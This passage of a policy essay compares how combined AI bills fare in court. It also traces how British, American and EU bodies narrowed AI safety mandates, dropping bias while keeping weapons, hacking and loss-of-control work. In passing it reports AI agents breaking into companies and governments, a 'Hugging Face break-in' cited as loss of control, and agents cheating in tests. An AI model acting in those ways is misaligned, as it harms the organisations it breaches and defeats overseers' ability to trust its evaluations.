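The judge then applies California's three questions. Each duty has its own section, so the text would still make sense without the misinformation part, and the weapons rules could work by themselves. The third question is harder. The judge must decide whether legislators would have chosen the surviving part over nothing, even if they would have preferred the whole bill. This favours keeping the weapons rules. But a combined bill often passes because legislators traded votes, and the trade is evidence that neither half would have passed alone. In Utah, the House Speaker had complained publicly that a combined bill went beyond protecting children. If such a bill had passed and lost its children's half in court, a company could have quoted him to argue that the legislature would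 never have enacted the other half.

The block is most likely to spread to the rest of the law through the 60-day period, which depends on documents that the judge has just blocked, as the 90-day period in the design code did. The trade group would argue that the legislature would not have exposed companies to penalties without that period. The same argument persuaded one federal judge to block the whole design code, and it took an appeal to undo the order.

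Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court would independently block the weapons rules 10% of the time, the children's plan 50% of the time and the misinformation duty 90% of the time. Suppose also that when a judge blocks the children's plan, the misinformation duty or both, there is a 20% chance that the judge blocks the entire law. At least one of those two parts would be blocked 95% of the time, so the weapons rules would fall with the rest of the law in 19% of cases. Their total risk would be 10% + (90% × 19%), or about 27%. Without the misinformation duty, it would be 19%. If better drafting cut the chance of a full block from 20% to 5%, the risk would be about 14% even with all three parts. In this example, putting the weapons rules in a combined bill could nearly triple their risk or add only about 4 percentage points, depending on what else is in the bill and how it is drafted.

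### Writing a law that survives

The usual answer to this problem is a severability clause, which in California creates a presumption in favour of keeping a law's valid parts. But AB 2839 was struck down despite having such a clause, while the design code had none and recovered most of its provisions on appeal. The structure of the law matters more. A judge can more easily separate valid parts from invalid ones when a law requires separate plans, each with its own penalties and deadlines, than when it requires a single document, as Nebraska's combined bill does.

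Legislators can also regulate a product's design instead of its content. This approach helped families in court when Judge Conway declined, early in the Garcia case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. It also helped California in August 2026, when a judge refused to block its law on addictive social media feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge saw a personalised feed as a mirror of the user's own interests, not as speech. But design rules can still fail in court. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to another part of the same law, which hid like counts from minors by default, and found that it would probably fail. The design code's rule on manipulative design also failed, because it was vague.

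Child-safety rules can survive in court if legislators write them narrowly. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, points out that the appeals court has rejected most of NetChoice's case against California's two main children's laws. Johnson filed a brief for Common Sense Media in support of California, and much of the state's success came from gaps in NetChoice's evidence, which a better-prepared challenger could fill. Still, legislators can fix vague wording by amending a law. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* notes that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina leave out the phrases the judges found unclear. Nebraska's combined bill was also more precise than California's code, because it covered only serious harms that would be intentional or reckless if a person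 caused them.

A bill that combines catastrophic risk with narrow rules for children therefore carries much less legal risk than one that adds misinformation or bias in training. The drawback of leaving those subjects out is that they matter to the civil-rights groups in the coalition against preemption, and Colorado's new law shows that these groups may get only disclosure rules.

Separate bills would protect the catastrophic-risk rules from a shared injunction, but not from a bad precedent. If an appeals court accepted xAI's claim that building a model is an expressive act, developers could use the ruling against any law that tells them how to train their models, including one meant to stop a model from helping with a weapon. A state that lost a weak case over bias could therefore damage a frontier law it had carefully kept separate.

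## What happens when one public body is responsible for both

Governments have to decide whether the same officials should deal with both biased software and bioweapons. A public body's mandate, the list of tasks that a law or a minister gives it, determines whom it hires and so what it becomes good at. In early 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers, and it had just recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive neuroscientist, to lead its work on AI's effects on society. It would have had no reason to hire him if its mandate had covered only weapons.

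An institute responsible for both everyday harms and catastrophic risks won't necessarily put equal effort into each. Suppose it has 60 testers and a company gives it 20 working days with a new model, which allows 1,200 person-days of testing. If the weapons and hacking tests take 1,000 of them, 200 are left for everything else. The weapons tests will usually come first because missing a dangerous weapons capability is the worse mistake.

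A public body's mandate also affects who will want to attack it. A minister who dislikes one of its tasks can remove its director, cut its budget or rewrite its remit, and its other tasks may suffer too. A narrow mandate reduces that danger, but it can leave no one responsible for the harms it excludes. Another body can deal with those harms only if it has the staff and legal powers.

### Britain narrows its institute

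Britain's AI Safety Institute started with a very wide mandate. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced it in November 2023 and said it would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the four kinds of risk the institute was to evaluate: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. The institute would not regulate anyone. A House of Lords committee still thought the government's view of AI safety was too narrow, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

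Labour won the July 2024 election and left the mandate unchanged for seven months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. That may be true of most of its testing, but not of its 2023 remit.

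Kyle kept some everyday harms along with catastrophic risks. He set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, both of which already have identifiable victims. The everyday harms he kept were mostly crimes already, and he dropped those that involve disagreements about what is fair or true.

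Kyle (2025) explained where work on bias would be handled in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He pointed to the department's work on AI assurance (checking that systems do what their makers promise) and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination. These may well be useful, but he did not name anyone who would test the most capable models for bias.

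Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for these harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also quotes Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, who called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. AI Now objected instead to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, because it thought using frontier models in national security work carried serious risks of its own.

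The timing suggests that American politics played a part. Earlier that week Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that governments should not be too risk-averse about AI, and Kyle struck "a very similar note", according to Fortune (2025). Britain and the United States had also both refused to sign the summit's declaration. If Kyle hoped to stay on good terms with Washington, he succeeded only for a while. The institute has no legal power to see unreleased models, so it depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

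In other respects the institute has done well since the change. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 drew interest from other governments. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, along with £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) note that the institute also survived another change of prime minister, when Andy Burnham took office in July. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) links one of its leaders to Burnham's AI taskforce.

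The narrower mandate may not explain the institute's funding. AI agents also broke into real companies and governments in 2026, and any government would have wanted more people who could test them. Nobody knows whether an institute that still had a bias team would have received less money.

Some work on everyday harms has also continued under the new name. The AI Security Institute features a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. It also found that nearly 10% of British people use AI for emotional purposes every week, according to Wikiwand's *AI Security Institute*. Persuasion is close to the old subject of misinformation, but researchers can measure how much a chatbot changes people's minds without ruling on which political claims are false, so the topic doesn't put ministers in an awkward position.

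Bias has fared worse. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the government wanted most AI regulated "at the point of use" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), which leaves it to each industry's regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank generally keen on AI, has warned that many of these regulators lack the money, powers and expertise they need, so concerns about bias, privacy and misinformation go "insufficiently addressed". Discrimination in hiring is still illegal in Britain, and a rejected applicant can go to a tribunal, but no public body has the job of running the hiring tool on thousands of applications to see whom it turns away.

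The institute's success also gives it no authority. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of powers to see models and stop releases, of compulsory incident reports, and of redress for people harmed. The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, and measures against misuse, and it argues that each would fall short alone. Several bodies could carry out this combined strategy.

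### The American centre loses its reports

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST's main guidance on AI, published in 2023, listed fairness as a quality of trustworthy systems. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

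That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation "for far too long", MeriTalk reported.

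In July Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", one of a series of AI orders described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives ideas about diversity and inclusion as the main example of ideology. The administration's AI plan, published the same day, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance.

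Under Biden, the government mostly used "bias" to mean software that treats some groups of people worse than others, but under Trump it uses the word for models that lean towards politics the administration dislikes. The order covers what the government buys and gives CAISI no new job, but NIST staff almost certainly understood what the administration wanted.

The centre has since changed its name again. Trump wants people to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, a campaign that Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, illustrates with a cabinet secretary who corrected a reporter for saying "AI" while every flight in the country was grounded. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its present tasks:

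- write voluntary guidelines and standards for the security of AI systems, together with the rest of NIST;
- agree voluntary tests with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- compare American AI systems with those of rivals, and look for back doors and foreign influence in the latter;
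- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent the United States abroad against foreign rules that it considers burdensome.

Children, jobs and discrimination do not appear. Loss of control is also missing, although it was one of the British institute's original subjects and the Hugging Face break-in has surely demonstrated the risk by now. The staff have addressed it indirectly by writing about agents that cheat in tests, and NIST now offers guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of models.

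The testing has continued. CAISI still has voluntary agreements with the main developers, a process that began under the Biden administration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A taskforce on national security testing, which brings together the centre, the defence and energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others, has grown since the change of government, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the campaign group ARI, MacKenzie attributes this continuity to support from both parties for the institute's core mission.

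But dropping the contested subjects did not protect the centre from political interference. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration disliked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page on the centre's testing agreements with three companies. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts these events and concludes that the centre has been "sidelined". The office of Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, published a letter questioning the halt to publication (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

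Trump meanwhile gave the most important new task to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June order published in the Federal Register, created a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to qualify, and developers may then choose to let the government examine them for up to 30 days. NIST's director is involved only through the commerce secretary, whom the other agencies must consult. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

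The administration finished the framework in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached other companies (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges who has crossed it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Moving AI testing into the security agencies gives it powerful protectors, but classified scores would give the public little help in judging whether a company's published safety plan is honest.

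CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer, while the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Even if Britain's extra £120 million (about $161 million) is spread over three years, it will provide more than three times the American centre's 2026 budget each year. Both institutes had dropped bias from their work by 2026, so the gap in resources must have another cause.

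### One European law, two timetables

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both agendas. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, including suitable training data and human oversight. Separate duties apply to companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights, so it could cover mass discrimination as well as a pandemic.

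The act also divides supervision. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. So different officials usually deal with the hiring tool and the bioweapon, even though one law covers both.

Independent experts wrote a code of practice to tell model developers how to comply, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies may sign it or show compliance in some other way. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the riskiest models must always assess four risks:

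1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. loss of control;
3. help with large cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

For every other danger, including discrimination and harm to other fundamental rights, the developer identifies the risks and decides whether any are systemic. The full duties of assessment apply only to risks it judges systemic. A developer that trains a model on prejudiced text is therefore the first to decide whether the prejudice matters enough to study.

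The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination next to weapons and cyberattacks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had moved it to a list of additional risks that developers might consider, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested. A respectable argument for the move is that how a model discriminates depends heavily on who uses it and for what, and the rules on high-risk uses already cover the employer and the vendor. The change also made the code easier to accept. Elon Musk's xAI, which later sued Colorado over its discrimination law, signed the safety and security chapter but refused the chapters on transparency and copyright.

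That argument depends on the rules for high-risk uses taking effect on time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus package.

| Part of the AI Act | Main harms | Original start | Latest start under the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Everyday | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | Both, with catastrophe foremost in the code | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Unchanged |
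| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Everyday | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Everyday | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Almost all of the delays affected rules on everyday harms. The duties that cover discrimination by a hiring tool would be delayed by up to 16 months, while the dates for those that cover bioweapons didn't change. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, so the delays don't show that one agenda pushed the other aside. Those standards have to suit thousands of vendors in many industries, and national governments had been slow to name their supervisors. The rules on the most capable models concern perhaps a dozen companies and one office in Brussels. A law that combines the two agendas can therefore have one in force while the other waits, simply because the second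 takes more work to implement.

The same proposal would have brought some of the two agendas together by making the AI Office responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. One office would then have overseen both ChatGPT and the model underneath it, which is where everyday harms and catastrophic risks have the closest technical link. A vendor's hiring tool built on another company's model would have stayed with the national authorities.

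### A report and a regulator

Combining the subjects is much easier for a body that only summarises evidence and doesn't have to fund programmes or enforce rules. After the 2023 summit in Britain, some 30 governments backed an International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, in January 2025, sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, and included job losses and environmental damage among the systemic risks.

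Ministers can still choose which parts to use. In his letter telling Onwurah that the institute would not focus on bias, Kyle cited the same report's warning that dangers might come from the models themselves. He did not mention that the report also covered bias. The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on risks from the most capable systems. It had chapters on jobs and on people's autonomy, including their reliance on AI companions, but none devoted to bias.

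Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 developed in the opposite direction, starting with a narrow subject and widening. Parliament passed it mainly to protect children from illegal and harmful material on social media. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The act was not written for chatbots, but in November 2024 Ofcom told companies that it covered many of them. It covers services on which users make characters for one another, like Character.AI, and chatbots that search the web. Chatbots that had neither feature and only talked privately with one user were largely not covered.

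This gap became a political problem in January 2026, when Ofcom began to investigate X after its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could investigate how the images spread on X, but said the act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok app made them. In February the government promised to apply the act's duties on illegal content to every chatbot.

Ofcom can fine a company whose chatbot hurts children, but it was not set up to test whether a model can help a terrorist or escape its developer. The AI Security Institute can test for both risks but cannot fine anyone. Their work overlaps somewhat, since terrorist material is among the illegal content that services must deal with. A regulator investigating a chatbot could ask the institute for technical help, which would combine their expertise without merging the bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the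 institute must not overstretch its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. Having to handle thousands of consumer complaints would quickly overstretch them.

### Which tasks survived

| Task | British institute | American centre | EU code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Kept and expanded | Kept, but the NSA leads the new hacking tests | Always assessed |
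| Loss of control | Kept | Missing from the task list | Always assessed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Still studied | Only influence by foreign rivals | Always assessed |
| Fraud and child abuse images | New team in 2025 | Missing from the task list | Left to the developer's judgement |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Dropped | Left to the developer's judgement |

Weapons and hacking stayed on the agenda everywhere. One reason is that no party wants to side with people who make nerve agents, whereas politicians sincerely disagree about what counts as discrimination or misinformation. Security work also has established allies, such as defence laboratories and intelligence agencies, with budgets and access to ministers. Companies are more willing to cooperate on security too, because a developer that learns of a security hole can fix it before a criminal finds it, while a finding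 of bias may be used in a lawsuit. Their cooperation matters a great deal to institutes that can see new models only with the developers' permission.

Loss of control fared worse than weapons, which suggests that tasks weren't divided simply into everyday harms and catastrophes. The tasks most likely to survive were those that looked like matters of crime or national security. Fraud fit that description but loss of control did not, at least in the view of the administration that wrote the American list.

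The evidence that a contested task endangers a public body's other tasks is weaker than it looks. Each government removed bias from its institute's work but kept the institute and its other tasks, so the contested task was the one that suffered. A quarrel over Anthropic and a struggle for influence in the White House later damaged the American centre, which was exposed to both because its tasks were not written into law.

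Kyle and Lutnick could change a mandate with an announcement because it was set by ministerial decision rather than by law. The European Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree even to a delay, and Ofcom's duties under the Online Safety Act can be reduced only if the UK Parliament votes to do so. People who want a public body to keep dealing with discrimination would therefore gain more from giving a regulator a separate statutory duty than from a line in the remit of an institute for frontier models.

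American lawmakers have considered something like this for the testing half. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June 2026, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. That would make it harder for a president to sideline the centre. But the list of tasks it would put into law leaves out discrimination and harm to children, so a later government would have to go back to Congress to restore them.
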